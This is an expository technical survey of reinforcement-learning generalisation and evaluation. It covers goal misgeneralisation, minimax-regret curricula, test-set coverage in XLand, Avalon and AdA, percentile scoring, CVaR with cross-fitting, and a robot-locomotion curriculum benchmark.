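A generator may produce levels that separate the intended goal from a rival, but only rarely. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a few may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that a share α of the training levels are separating levels. An agent that follows the rival goal perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each separating level, so

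average return of this agent ≥ best possible average − α.

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can end with any policy whose average is within ε of the best, and α is no greater than ε, then it can end with the agent that has the wrong goal. Separating levels may be much more common when the agent is used. If their share is then β and the agent loses more than *C* on each, its average falls short of the best by more than β*C*. If one training level in 100 is separating, the wrong goal lowers the agent's average in training by at most 0.01, but the agent could lose nearly everything if all the levels it later faces are separating.

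Held-out levels from the same generator are little help in detecting a wrong goal. If 1% of levels separate the intended goal from the wrong one, a test of 1,000 levels would contain about ten of them, and evaluators could easily mistake ten failures for ordinary errors. If only one level in 100,000 did so, the test would have about a 1% chance of containing any.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid games based on those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in a corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the third game has keys and chests. They varied the share of separating levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents on 256 separating levels. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, agents needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and keys games, and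 about 1% in the dish game. Below that, they remained capable but learned the wrong goal. They did badly on separating levels, although they still did well on the other levels and were good at reaching the corner or the dish.

These shares amount to many levels. Going by the published settings, an ordinary training run in the corner game covers about 1.6 million mazes. At a share of 1%, the cheese was away from the corner in about 15,000 of them, but the agents still learned to go to the corner. Longer training helped only slightly. In the dish game, agents trained with one separating level in 1,000 gradually stopped making the mistake after 200 million steps, but at lower shares even 1.5 billion steps were not enough.

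The thresholds also depend on how each game presents its objects. The dish appears in six layers of the agent's input and the cheese in only one, a choice the researchers made to encourage the wrong goal. When the dish appeared in a single layer, all the training methods were fairly robust even at low shares. The 1% and 10% figures therefore can't be assumed to hold in other games.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with methods that concentrate on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return is far below the best achievable. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods should find the rare levels that separate the two goals and repeat them. In theory, if a policy can recognise every level, some policy has zero regret on all of them. Training that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case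 regret must then produce an agent that loses at most ε on any mix of levels, which rules out any rival goal that would make it lose more than ε.

The results depended on how well the method estimated regret. The best combination was ACCEL, the level-editing method, with an exact calculation of the highest possible return on each level. It avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every share tested, down to one separating level in 100,000. But the exact calculation requires a program that can solve the game. A more realistic version uses the agent's highest return on the level so far as an estimate of the best possible return. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. In the keys game, ACCEL with the realistic estimate did worse than ordinary training, probably because the agent seldom does well by chance on a level with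 few chests, so the method underestimates its regret there. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* finds that current estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and proposes a better one. The new estimate may also help with wrong goals if it gives high values to separating levels.

Even agents that did well on average could fail on particular levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took a single maze, moved the cheese to 122 different positions and tested one agent from each training set-up. Agents trained with more advanced methods succeeded with more positions, but some agents still failed at certain ones.

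When the training mix contained no separating levels, the regret-based methods could not find any to repeat. One version of ACCEL, whose edits could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, still prevented the wrong goal. It relied on a correct reward on the levels it created. The method worked without anyone naming the rival goal in advance, but someone had to let the editor change the feature that had never varied.

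## How much of the XLand task space do its test tasks cover?

In CoinRun the goal is always the same, and researchers had to move the coin to find out which goal an agent had learned. In XLand, which DeepMind introduced in 2021, the goal changes from game to game. Stooke and colleagues give the agent its goal as part of its input, so they can test it on goals that never came up in training. They can test only a minute part of XLand's task space, so what a good score is evidence for depends on how they chose that part.

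### A world, a goal for each player, and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and the policies of any co-players. The world is the starting state, which consists of a grid of floor tiles at different heights, the ramps between them, and the positions of the objects and of up to three players. Each player also has a gadget, which can freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or another player from the world for three. The game is a list of goals, one per player, and players can't see each other's goals. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes of play, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each step on which its goal is satisfied.

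Goals are built from predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the current state. There are 212 predicates: 18 about a player holding an object, 54 about two things being within a metre of each other, 74 about one thing seeing another, and 66 about something being on a floor of a certain colour. A player's goal has up to three options joined by "or", and each option has up to three predicates joined by "and". Any predicate can be negated. One possible goal is "hold the purple sphere and don't let the opponent see me, or be near the yellow cube". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker.

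Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ layouts for worlds of 9 by 9 tiles. They considered only every second tile, which leaves 25 tiles with six possible heights each, or 6²⁵ arrangements. In a random sample of 200,000 arrangements, about 0.07% let a player travel from any tile to any other. Multiplying 6²⁵ by this fraction gives a lower bound of about 2 × 10¹⁶ layouts.

The paper also puts the number of two-player games in which each goal has three options of three predicates at more than 10³⁷. Neither exponent is exact. The paper describes the layout figure as corrected for the eight symmetries of a square, but dividing 2 × 10¹⁶ by eight gives only 2.5 × 10¹⁵. The published formula for games gives a lower bound of about 2 × 10³⁴ with 200 predicates, or 10⁴⁰ if each predicate's negation counts separately. Nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of any of these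 totals.

### How DeepMind chose the test tasks

A purely random sample of a few thousand tasks could miss whole kinds of world and game. Stooke and colleagues therefore chose test tasks from a smaller part of the space and spread them evenly across the features they considered important.

To make the worlds, they first trained a separate agent on a simple finding task, starting in an open room. A program repeatedly made small changes to existing worlds, and the agent played each new version 100 times. If it earned a reward at least once but in fewer than half the attempts, the world joined the training set. Worlds left the set once they became too easy or too hard, so the set grew more complex as the agent improved. They saved the whole history and sampled evenly across it to get both simple early worlds and complicated late ones. They also added worlds with two features that had rarely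 appeared, central islands and door-like bottlenecks.

This procedure covers a wide range of difficulty in finding an object, but not other kinds of difficulty. For example, a world can be easy to search but still make it hard to keep a sphere from rolling away.

The games needed a different method, based on how the players' goals interact. For example, one player might have to hold a yellow sphere while the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. Each goal can be met or not, so there are four combinations. Neither player earns a reward in one of them, so the game's exploration difficulty is 1/4. At least one player earns a reward in the other three, and only one player does in two of those three, so the game's competitiveness is 2/3. Cooperativeness is 1 minus competitiveness, here 1/3. Balance is the highest cooperativeness that any recolouring of the objects in the goals could produce,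 and is a rough check on whether one player has an easier job.

Games made from random predicates are almost never fully competitive. The researchers therefore used a search program that edits a goal step by step, for example by negating a predicate or copying an option from the other player, until the game has roughly the desired competitiveness and balance. They took the same number of games from each of several ranges of competitiveness and balance, and within each range they took equal numbers of games with different numbers of options and predicates. They excluded trivial games, in which every policy does equally well. To keep the games easy for people to understand, they allowed at most three options per goal, three predicates per option, and six different predicates per game.

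The result was 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. Each pair appears with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 test tasks. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the rest are agents from earlier stages of the project, some of them trained only on simpler games.

The larger total makes the test sound broader than it is. Playing one game with seven co-players shows how much the co-player matters in that game, but adds no new games or worlds. Seven is also a small sample of the ways another player could behave, and a single unfamiliar partner misled Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent.

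### What the hold-out rule keeps out

Training can't include a test game or a recoloured copy of one. If a test game rewards the player for holding a purple sphere near a black cube, for example, the same game with a yellow sphere is excluded too. The predicates use three shapes, each in three colours. A recolouring can rearrange each shape's colours separately, in six ways, so a game can have up to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 versions, including the original. Hide and seek has only one version, because its goals don't mention any objects.

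A rule that excludes test games from training matters most for small games. If each player's goal is a single predicate or its negation, there are only 424 × 424 = 179,776 possible two-player games, so a training generator could easily produce one from the test set. With larger games, an accidental match is extremely unlikely even without the rule.

The paper's main text suggests a wider separation than this. It describes a validation set, a further 2,900 world-game pairs used to guide training, as excluding all games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set. It refers to Appendix A.3 for details, but the appendix gives no distance. According to the appendix, the researchers made a single list of games, no two of which could be made identical by recolouring, and divided it between the test and validation sets. They then rejected any training game that matched a game in either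 set. They treated worlds the same way, apart from the recolouring.

The only documented separation is therefore that no test game or world exactly matches one in training, counting games that differ only in colour as matches. A training game could still differ from a test game by one predicate. For a goal with a single option of three predicates, there are 3 × 209 = 627 ways to replace one predicate, and the rule excludes only the resulting goals that match another held-out game. A training world could likewise differ from a test world by one tile.

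Some test games may also closely resemble validation games. Training uses validation scores to decide which agents to copy and which to replace, so it can favour agents that do well on games similar to the test games. Training games come from a similar generator too, although a filter removes those that are too easy or too hard for the agent at that point in training. The test therefore measures whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts, and many of these combinations may closely resemble ones it has practised.

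### Counting combinations

Stooke and colleagues don't calculate what share of the possible combinations their test includes. The calculations below are not from the paper, but they use only its published numbers.

The limits on the size of a test game exclude most of the space. Six predicates give 232 possible options of one to three predicates, counting negations, and 2,081,388 possible goals of one to three options. There are about 1.17 × 10¹¹ ways to choose six predicates from 212. Multiplying that by the number of goals for each of two players gives at most about 5 × 10²³ games, which is less than a ten-trillionth of 10³⁷. The formula that gives 10³⁷ counts only goals with nine different predicates, so none of the games it counts would be allowed in the test.

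Counting small groups of predicates better shows how thoroughly the test samples what remains. A set of 212 predicates contains 212 × 211 / 2 = 22,366 pairs and 212 × 211 × 210 / 6 = 1,565,620 triples. A game with six predicates contains 15 pairs and 20 triples. The table shows the most pairs and triples that 1,678 different games could include if they all used six predicates and never repeated a combination.

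| Combination | Number possible | Most the test can include | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs anywhere in a game | 22,366 | 25,170 | possibly all |
| Triples anywhere in a game | 1,565,620 | 33,560 | 2.1% |
| Triples anywhere in a game, ignoring object colours | 99,756 | 33,560 | 34% |
| Triples within one option of the tested player's goal | 1,565,620 | 5,034 | 0.3% |

The true shares must be lower. Many test games have fewer than six predicates because the researchers deliberately included simple games. The generator also picks only three predicates freely and recolours those to make the other three, so the six are closely related.

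The third row counts triples in the most favourable way. Stooke and colleagues expect an object's colour to have a negligible effect on difficulty, and if they are right, an agent that succeeds with one triple should also succeed with its recoloured versions. Even by this count, the test misses at least two thirds of the triples. The last row is stricter. It counts a triple only if the tested player has to satisfy all of it at once, because a triple split between two players' goals is a different and often easier problem.

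Even a small random sample of tasks can estimate an agent's average performance, so the test is useful despite its low coverage. The researchers gave rare kinds of game the same weight as common ones, so the average is over an artificial mixture, but it is still meaningful.

It is harder to rule out rare failures or failures on particular games. If an agent succeeded on all of 1,678 independently drawn games, one could be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.18% of the games the generator produces. In a space this large, that could be an enormous number of games, and the test would not identify them.

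### Does it help that the space is smooth?

Coverage would matter much less if an agent always did about equally well on similar tasks. Each test result would then apply to the untested tasks around it as well. To state this precisely, let *R(π, x)* be the expected return of policy π on task *x*, and let *d(x, x′)* be the distance between two tasks by some measure. Performance is smooth if there is a constant *L* such that

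|*R(π, x)* − *R(π, x′)*| ≤ *L* × *d(x, x′)* for every pair of tasks.

If *L* were known and small, a few thousand well-spaced test tasks could support predictions about many other tasks. Stooke and colleagues describe XLand as smooth, but they prove this only for the games, and their proofs don't involve an agent.

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" defines the distance between two goals as the share of all combinations of true and false predicates in which one goal gives a reward and the other doesn't. It then shows that a small change in a goal can cause only a small change in exploration difficulty. For a single goal, exploration difficulty is the share of combinations without a reward, so if two goals disagree in 5% of combinations, their difficulties can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

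Similar bounds hold for cooperativeness and competitiveness, but they become weak when rewards are rare. Either measure can change by at most the distance divided by 1 − *k*, where *k* is the game's exploration difficulty. When *k* is 0.99, the bound allows a change of 0.01 in one goal to turn a fully cooperative game into a fully competitive one.

The distance is also a poor guide to how similar two goals are for an agent. If predicates are independent, exactly one of "be near the purple sphere" and "be near the yellow sphere" is true in two of the four combinations, so the distance between these goals is 1/2. Two goals that each require three predicates, with none in common, are each satisfied in 1/8 of combinations. Exactly one of them is satisfied in 2 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/32 of combinations, so their distance is only about 0.22. Two unrelated goals can therefore be closer than two goals that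 differ only in colour, because demanding goals are unsatisfied in most combinations, and combinations where both are unsatisfied count as agreement.

Predicates also don't capture how hard a goal is to achieve physically. Suppose the goal is to have a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube, while the black and yellow cubes are not near each other. One of the eight true-or-false combinations of the three predicates satisfies this goal. As Stooke and colleagues point out, a far smaller share of physical arrangements does, because the cubes have to be roughly in a line with the purple one in the middle.

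To test whether the space of worlds is smooth, Stooke and colleagues made up to 30 small changes to each of a set of 9 by 9 worlds, then compared the change in floor heights with the change in the lengths of the shortest routes between tiles. The change in route lengths had a visible upper limit that rose with the change in floor heights, and they take this as a sign of smoothness. But they also found that changing a few tiles can greatly alter a world's character, and they present this as a strength because it makes the worlds diverse.

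Both findings can be true, because a limit on how fast something changes may still allow large changes. A small change in the overall pattern of routes can also make a big difference to one task. Suppose the agent has to reach a purple pyramid on a small platform, and only one ramp leads up to it. Replacing the ramp with a flat tile changes one tile in 81 and leaves most routes in the world as they were, but the agent now has to find another way up.

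The earlier experiments with moved coins and cheese also suggest that performance isn't smooth, even in much simpler worlds. Anyone using smoothness to justify XLand's test set would have to measure it in the agent's own scores, for example by changing test tasks one predicate or one tile at a time and recording how much the scores change.

### The successor's random sample

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind took a simpler approach to testing with XLand 2.0, which they used to train an agent called AdA. The main addition is production rules, which turn objects into other objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some or all of a rule may be hidden from the player, who then has to experiment. AdA can attempt the same task several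 times in a row and remember what happened.

Goals in XLand 2.0 are simpler: each is a single predicate or its negation, and most of the variety comes from the rules. To make a single-player task, the generator picks a goal and then adds one to four rules that the player must trigger in sequence to get the necessary objects. It also adds as many as ten distracting objects, and dead-end rules that can use up something the player needs. Finally, it randomly chooses which parts of the rules to hide. Bauer and colleagues estimate that this can produce at least 10⁴⁰ different tasks.

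The training tasks came from a pool sampled in advance rather than being generated throughout training. The largest pool has 25 billion tasks but only 500,000 games, each paired with each of 50,000 worlds. Models of the same size scored higher on the test after training on this pool than on one of 200 million tasks, and the larger of the two models benefited more.

The 1,000 test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Their floor layouts don't occur in training, and the researchers redrew any game whose goal and rules matched a training game, so these are fresh levels in the sense used earlier. The first XLand balanced its test tasks across buckets, but this test set doesn't, so rare kinds of task are rare in the test too.

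AdA's test tasks are a random sample from its generator, so its average score on them estimates its average over the whole generator. But the sample will probably miss any situation that occurs in only one task in 10,000. The first XLand's test set can't be used to estimate an agent's average over the training generator, because its designers deliberately changed the proportions of tasks.

Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that these test tasks provide information only about the distribution they came from. For example, one of their hand-built tasks requires the player to use one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. Human players could solve this task and AdA couldn't, but an agent that fails it could still have a high average on the 1,000 random tasks.

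### Holding out whole combinations in Avalon

Researchers can also start with a short list of skills and withhold every task that combines them, instead of sampling from an enormous list of possible combinations. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) does this with a survival game in generated three-dimensional landscapes, where the player has to find food and avoid predators and falls. The controls, the physics and the rule for calculating reward never change. The reward is the change in the player's energy, which rises when the player eats and falls when the player gets hurt.

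Avalon has 20 tasks, each with its own world generator. Sixteen are basic tasks in which the player must overcome at most one obstacle, such as a cliff, a gap or a door, before eating. The other four combine basic skills. In "navigate", several obstacles stand between the player and the food. "Find" is similar, but the food may be out of sight at the start. "Gather" has several pieces of fruit, and "survive" can include elements of every other task. In one of the benchmark's standard set-ups, agents train only on the 16 basic tasks and are then tested on all 20, with 50 fixed worlds per task.

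This separates training from test tasks much more cleanly than XLand does. The agent has practised each skill, but never in a world that requires several in a row, so training cannot include a close variant of a combined task. It is also feasible to test most combinations, since 16 skills form only 120 pairs and 560 triples. The four combined tasks have a total of 200 test worlds. The drawbacks are that someone had to choose the 16 skills, and that even a test of every pair would include very few of the possible landscapes.

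Albrecht and colleagues scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and the average human player gets 1. Their best agent, trained for 500 million steps, averaged 0.274 on new worlds from the basic tasks and 0.042 on the combined tasks. Among the combined tasks, it scored highest on "survive" (0.085) and lowest on "find" (0.013).

The scores don't establish that the agent couldn't combine its skills, because weakness in the individual skills alone could explain the combined score of 0.042. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that an agent gets past each obstacle 27.4% of the time and that its attempts are independent. It would get past two in a row 7.5% of the time and three in a row 2.1% of the time, and the combined score lies between these figures.

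Albrecht and colleagues also trained agents on all 20 tasks, including the combined ones, and these agents did no better on the combined tasks than agents that had never seen them. This supports the explanation above, since it means the low scores weren't caused by holding the tasks out. Researchers can't test whether an agent combines skills in new ways until it is good at the separate skills, and the agents of 2022 were not.

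## What does a percentile score show, and what does it hide?

Testing one agent on all of XLand's test tasks produces 11,746 returns. Researchers have to condense that list to compare agents, and Stooke and colleagues rejected the two obvious summaries, the average and the worst result.

The first problem with averaging returns is that some tasks allow much higher returns than others. An XLand episode can earn at most 900. A player that starts beside the sphere it has to hold can earn nearly all of that, while 50 may be a good return for a player that needs most of the episode to arrange some cubes. In an average of returns, going from 0 to 50 on the hard task counts the same as going from 850 to 900 on the easy one. Dividing each return by the best possible return for that task would fix this, but the average could still hide failures on particular tasks, as in the maze example earlier.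 An average also needs a population of tasks to average over, and Stooke and colleagues wanted general ability, with no particular mixture of tasks in mind.

An agent's expected average on any mixture of the tested tasks can't be lower than its worst expected result on a single task. But if even one task is impossible, every agent's worst result is zero, and the measure can't be used to rank agents or guide their training. A few per cent of XLand's test tasks turned out to be impossible.

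### From one goal to 51 numbers

The measure that Stooke and colleagues chose instead starts with an agent's performance on a single goal. For a policy π and a goal *g*,

*perf(π, g)* = min over co-players of [ average over worlds *w* of *R(π, w, g, co-players)* ].

*R* is the agent's expected return. The evaluators average *R* over worlds for each combination of co-players and co-player goals, then keep the lowest average.

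The next step is to turn this into a normalised score. Nobody knows the best possible return on an XLand game, so the reference return comes from a collection of existing agents:

*norm(g)* = max of *perf(π, g)* over all mixtures of the known agents.

A mixture picks one of the known agents at random, with fixed probabilities, and lets it play the episode. The maximum covers mixtures because in some games any single agent is easy to counter. XLand has a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player picks up a coloured sphere, and each colour earns a reward against only one of the other colours. Suppose a winning choice is worth 600 and there are three known agents, each of which always chooses a different colour. Each agent earns 0 against the co-player that counters it, so its performance is 0. An equal mixture of the three earns 200 on average against any of them, so the reference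 return is 200. This is the value of the game at its Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its mixture.

The normalised score is the ratio of the two:

*score(π, g)* = *perf(π, g)* / *norm(g)*.

Finally, the evaluators sort the scores on all the games and read off a percentile score at every whole number from 0 to 50:

*perc*<sub>k</sub>*(π)* = the *k*th percentile of *score(π, g)*, for *k* = 0, 1, …, 50.

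The first of these 51 numbers is the agent's worst score, and the last is its median. The list omits the percentiles above the median so that an agent can't make up for failing most games by excelling at a few. If an agent scores zero on more than half of the games, all 51 numbers are zero.

One agent beats another only if it is at least as good at every percentile and strictly better at one or more:

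*perc*<sub>k</sub>*(π)* ≥ *perc*<sub>k</sub>*(π′)* for every *k*, and *perc*<sub>k</sub>*(π)* > *perc*<sub>k</sub>*(π′)* for at least one *k*.

Comparing agents across percentiles is a Pareto comparison, which leaves many pairs of agents unranked. If one agent scores 0.5 on every game and another scores 0.3 at the 10th percentile and 0.9 at the median, neither ranks above the other.

The curve also gives a lower limit on participation, the share of tasks on which an agent earns any reward. For example, if the 5th percentile is above zero, the agent earns some reward on at least 95% of tasks.

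### The scores of 2021

DeepMind trained five generations of XLand agents, and each new generation started by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The first two generations learned through "self reward-play", in which an agent earns a reward for satisfying its goal, then another for undoing it, and so on. This encouraged the agents to explore and change things, but gave them no reason to stay in a rewarding state. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward.

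| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent, generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation was already high after the second generation. It then rose by only 4 points, while the 10th percentile more than tripled. An agent can evidently earn some reward on almost every task long before it performs well on nearly all of them.

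A new agent can score above 100% on the test set. The formula divides an agent's performance by the best performance known from a collection of agents, so an agent in that collection can't score above 100%. On the test set, the collection is fixed and consists of agents trained earlier in the project, so a new agent can outperform them. If their best mixture averages 300 rewarded steps on some game and the new agent averages 336, its score is 112%.

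The median of 112% means that on half of the test games the final agent beat the best mixture of older agents by at least 12%. It doesn't show how close the agent came to the best possible return, which might be 340 or 800 on a given game. A high score may also reflect poor play by the older agents. The final agent scored highest on competitive games, games with many predicates and games with few options. Stooke and colleagues describe these as the games where it improved most on the older agents, but its scores would also be high if the older agents were especially bad at them.

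Stooke and colleagues afterwards inspected the other 5% of tasks, where the agent earned nothing, and found four kinds. Some required the agent to get the other player onto a certain floor, and some to make the other player hold an object. One combined two predicates about which floor the other player was on. In the last, a rare physics bug had put the object out of reach. They judged that no human could solve any of these either. Removing these tasks raised participation from 95% to 100%, which is the basis for their claim that the agent scored in every test task that a human could solve.

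Removing impossible tasks is reasonable, because failing one reveals nothing about the agent. But the researchers looked for impossible tasks among the failures, after seeing the results, so the 100% depends on their judgement of the cases that would have lowered it. Whether a task is impossible can also depend on the co-player. For example, a player that tends to follow others can be led onto a floor. The agent failed a hand-built task of this kind, but could do it after half an hour of extra training.

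Removing the impossible tasks also changes the percentiles. If all the zeros come from impossible tasks and make up 5% of the list, the 10th percentile of the whole list is only about the 5th percentile of the possible tasks, since (10 − 5) / 95 is about 5.3%. The agent would then have scored at least 82% on nearly 95% of the possible tasks, which is more impressive than the headline figure.

### Two agents with one curve

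Sorting the scores discards the information about which task each one came from. In an invented test of ten tasks, the agent plays undisturbed in the first five, and an opponent tries to stop it in the last five.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Agent B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

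Sorted from worst to best, the scores in both rows are 0.0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0. Both agents therefore have a 10th percentile of 0.0, a 20th of 0.1, a median of 0.7 and a mean of 0.64, and both participate in 90% of tasks. They also do not differ under the Pareto rule. But A averages 0.90 on the undisturbed tasks and 0.38 against an opponent, and B's averages are the reverse. That difference matters when choosing an agent for a world full of opponents, but these summary scores hide it.

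The rule can even rank the wrong agent higher for a given purpose. If B's score on task 1 rises from 0 to 0.05, B beats A because it is better at the lowest percentile and equal at all the others. Yet B still fails task 1 almost completely, while A gets full marks on it. Because the curve stops at the median, a third agent whose five best scores were all 0.7 would tie with A, although its average would be only 0.54.

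A percentile score helps predict how an agent will do on a randomly drawn task. If the task comes from the same mixture as XLand's test set, the final agent has about a 90% chance of scoring at least 82% on it. Like an average, though, a percentile is a poor guide to how the agent will do on one particular task.

### What goes into each score

Other information is lost before the sorting starts. An agent counts as participating in a task if it earns a reward on just one of 900 steps. One hand-built task required keeping a sphere off the floor without holding it. A fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning rewards while it fell. That counts as participation just as a proper solution would. Some goals are also easy to satisfy by accident. A player whose goal is not to be seen may collect rewards by standing still behind a wall. A random agent's participation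 would therefore be a useful baseline, like the one Keshari proposed for Procgen scores.

Averaging over worlds can hide a failure in one of them. If a game has ten worlds, an agent might earn 400 in nine of them and always 0 in the tenth, where the only way up is a ramp it never uses. Its average is 360. With a reference return of 400, its score on the game is 0.9, well above the low percentiles, where one would look for failures. This problem doesn't arise when a game appears with only one world. For co-players, the formula takes the minimum instead of the average, so a single co-player that holds the agent to zero brings the score to zero.

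The reference return on the validation set, which guided training, changes between generations. After each generation, the best agent joins both the co-players and the collection of known agents. Suppose a policy earns 240 on a game where the reference is 300, for a score of 0.80. If the next generation raises the reference to 400, the same return of 240 scores 0.60. The policy may also earn less with the new co-players. Validation scores from different generations are therefore not comparable, but the test scores in the table above are, because the test set keeps the same co-players and reference throughout.

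Training also selected agents by the same kind of score that the paper reports. Each generation was a population of agents trained together. In the first two generations, the training system favoured agents with high participation on the validation set. After that, it compared agents only at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles, a shorter version of the 51-number rule. When one agent beat another at these three points, a copy of the winner with slightly altered training settings replaced the loser. The agent with the best 10th percentile then became the teacher for the next generation.

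This selection turned the 10th percentile and the median into targets as well as measurements. It would have done much less to remove a weakness that doesn't affect those percentiles, such as failing on 4% of possible tasks.

### Other ways to shorten the list

DeepMind simplified the measure for AdA, the agent it trained in XLand 2.0. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* mostly reports two points on the curve, the median and the 20th percentile. The reference also changed to what AdA itself earns on each task after further training on the test tasks, so a score of 1 means the agent does as well on a new task as it would after that training. This reference is probably harder to beat than a collection of older agents, but it is still not the best possible return.

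Enlarging the network, lengthening its memory, adding training tasks and starting from a trained teacher all raised both the median and the 20th percentile, and the paper finds each effect especially clear at the 20th percentile. This may be partly because a median already close to 1 has little room to rise. The 20th percentile can still hide many failures, since AdA could score zero on 199 of its 1,000 test tasks without affecting it.

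The paper also plots whole curves of sorted scores and concludes that AdA improves on over 80% of the tasks when it has more attempts. That figure seems to come from the gap between two sorted curves. If so, the objection from the ten-task example applies, because a sorted curve can rise along 80% of its length while scores on some individual tasks fall.

Other researchers use measures from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a 2021 paper by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues on comparing algorithms from only a few training runs. One is the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Another is the performance profile, which plots the share of results above each possible score. A profile of one agent's task scores contains the same information as a full percentile curve, with the axes swapped. If the 10th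 percentile is 0.82, then about 90% of scores lie above 0.82. XLand's 51 numbers are the lower half of a percentile curve.

The interquartile mean has the opposite purpose from a low percentile. It keeps a few extreme results from distorting a comparison, which is sensible if one training run in five crashed for no interesting reason. But if the scores belong to different tasks, it leaves out the lowest-scoring quarter of tasks, which anyone worried about failures would want to see.

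Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over a stated worst fraction of levels. In the ten-task example, the CVaR over the worst fifth is 0.05 for both agents. The average after dropping the two best and two worst scores is also the same for both, at 0.72. A and B have identical sorted lists of scores, so any number calculated from those lists will be the same for both agents.

CVaR can also underestimate an agent's performance on the worst levels if the same episodes are used to rank the levels and to score them. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) demonstrate this in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* with a simulation of 2,000 levels on which the agent's true success rate is always 0.5, so the true average over the worst quarter is also 0.5. They simulated four episodes per level, ranked the levels by the results and averaged the same results over the worst quarter,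 which gave 0.19.

A short calculation shows where this number comes from. With four fair coin flips, the chance of no successes is 1/16, or 6.25%, and the chance of exactly one is 4/16, or 25%. The worst quarter of levels therefore consists of the 6.25% with no successes and another 18.75% with one success in four. Its average is

(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25) / 25 = 0.1875.

The ranking has simply collected the unlucky levels and reported their bad luck as difficulty.

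Cross-fitting fixes this. The evaluators run every level in two separate passes, rank the levels by the first pass, and score the worst quarter on the second. They then swap the passes and average the two scores. Bad luck in one pass doesn't carry over to the other, and in the simulation the cross-fitted estimate was 0.49, as close to 0.5 as one could expect.

Cross-fitting can overestimate the average over the worst levels when levels differ in their true success rates. Suppose a quarter of the levels have a true success rate of 0.2 and the rest 0.8, so the true average over the worst quarter is 0.2. With four episodes per pass, some of the easier levels will score below some of the hard ones and take their places in the worst quarter. The expected cross-fitted estimate is about 0.29, compared with about 0.17 for the uncorrected method. More episodes per level would bring both closer to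 0.2.

Percentile curves are subject to the same noise. In the simulation with equally hard levels, the 5th percentile would be 0, the 10th would be 0.25, and participation would be about 94%, even though the agent can solve every level. A low percentile calculated from a handful of episodes may therefore partly reflect luck, so interpreting it requires knowing how many episodes were used for each score.

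### Fourteen ways to train a robot dog

The simulation is a small part of a benchmark that Gilewicz and colleagues published in October 2026. It is useful here because it applies most of these measures to the same agents. The agents control five simulated four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, Boston Dynamics' Spot and the W01-TEK, built at a university in Wrocław. The robots can't see the ground. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends at least a set distance, scaled to its size, from its starting point.

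A level is a patch of terrain described by eight numbers between 0 and 1, plus a random seed. The numbers control the slope, the height and width of stairs, the size and spacing of bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. To make a level easier, the generator moves all eight towards their values for flat ground:

θ<sub>d</sub> = θ<sub>flat</sub> + *d* × (θ − θ<sub>flat</sub>).

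At *d* = 1 the level is unchanged, and at *d* = 0 it is flat.

The benchmark compares fourteen curricula, or methods for choosing the training levels. Three draw levels at random, either from the full range, at a tenth of full difficulty or at mixed difficulties. A fourth, the terrain curriculum, is common in robotics. It moves robots to harder versions of a level once at least half of them succeed, and back to easier ones if they don't get far. Two methods replay selected levels: prioritised level replay, and SFL, which prioritises levels that the robot solves about half the time. Four are versions of ACCEL, the level-editing method. The last four are versions of PAIRED, which looks for levels on which one agent does better than another.

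Every method trained the same kind of network with the same learning algorithm, for 300 million steps on the W01-TEK and a billion on the other robots. Each method had five runs on each robot, for 350 runs in total. The evaluators tested each policy on 2,048 random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, the same levels at half difficulty, and another 2,048 at full difficulty. A held-out suite contains seven kinds of regular terrain that no method trained on, such as staircases, trenches and waves, with four strengths of each kind and 64 levels per strength.

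No method was best for every robot and set of levels. For each combination, Gilewicz and colleagues identify a top group, consisting of the method with the best average and every method not significantly below it. Of the 20 groups, the terrain curriculum is in 13 and ACCEL is in 11. Training on random levels from the full range is in none, even for full-difficulty levels, which are exactly what that method trains on.

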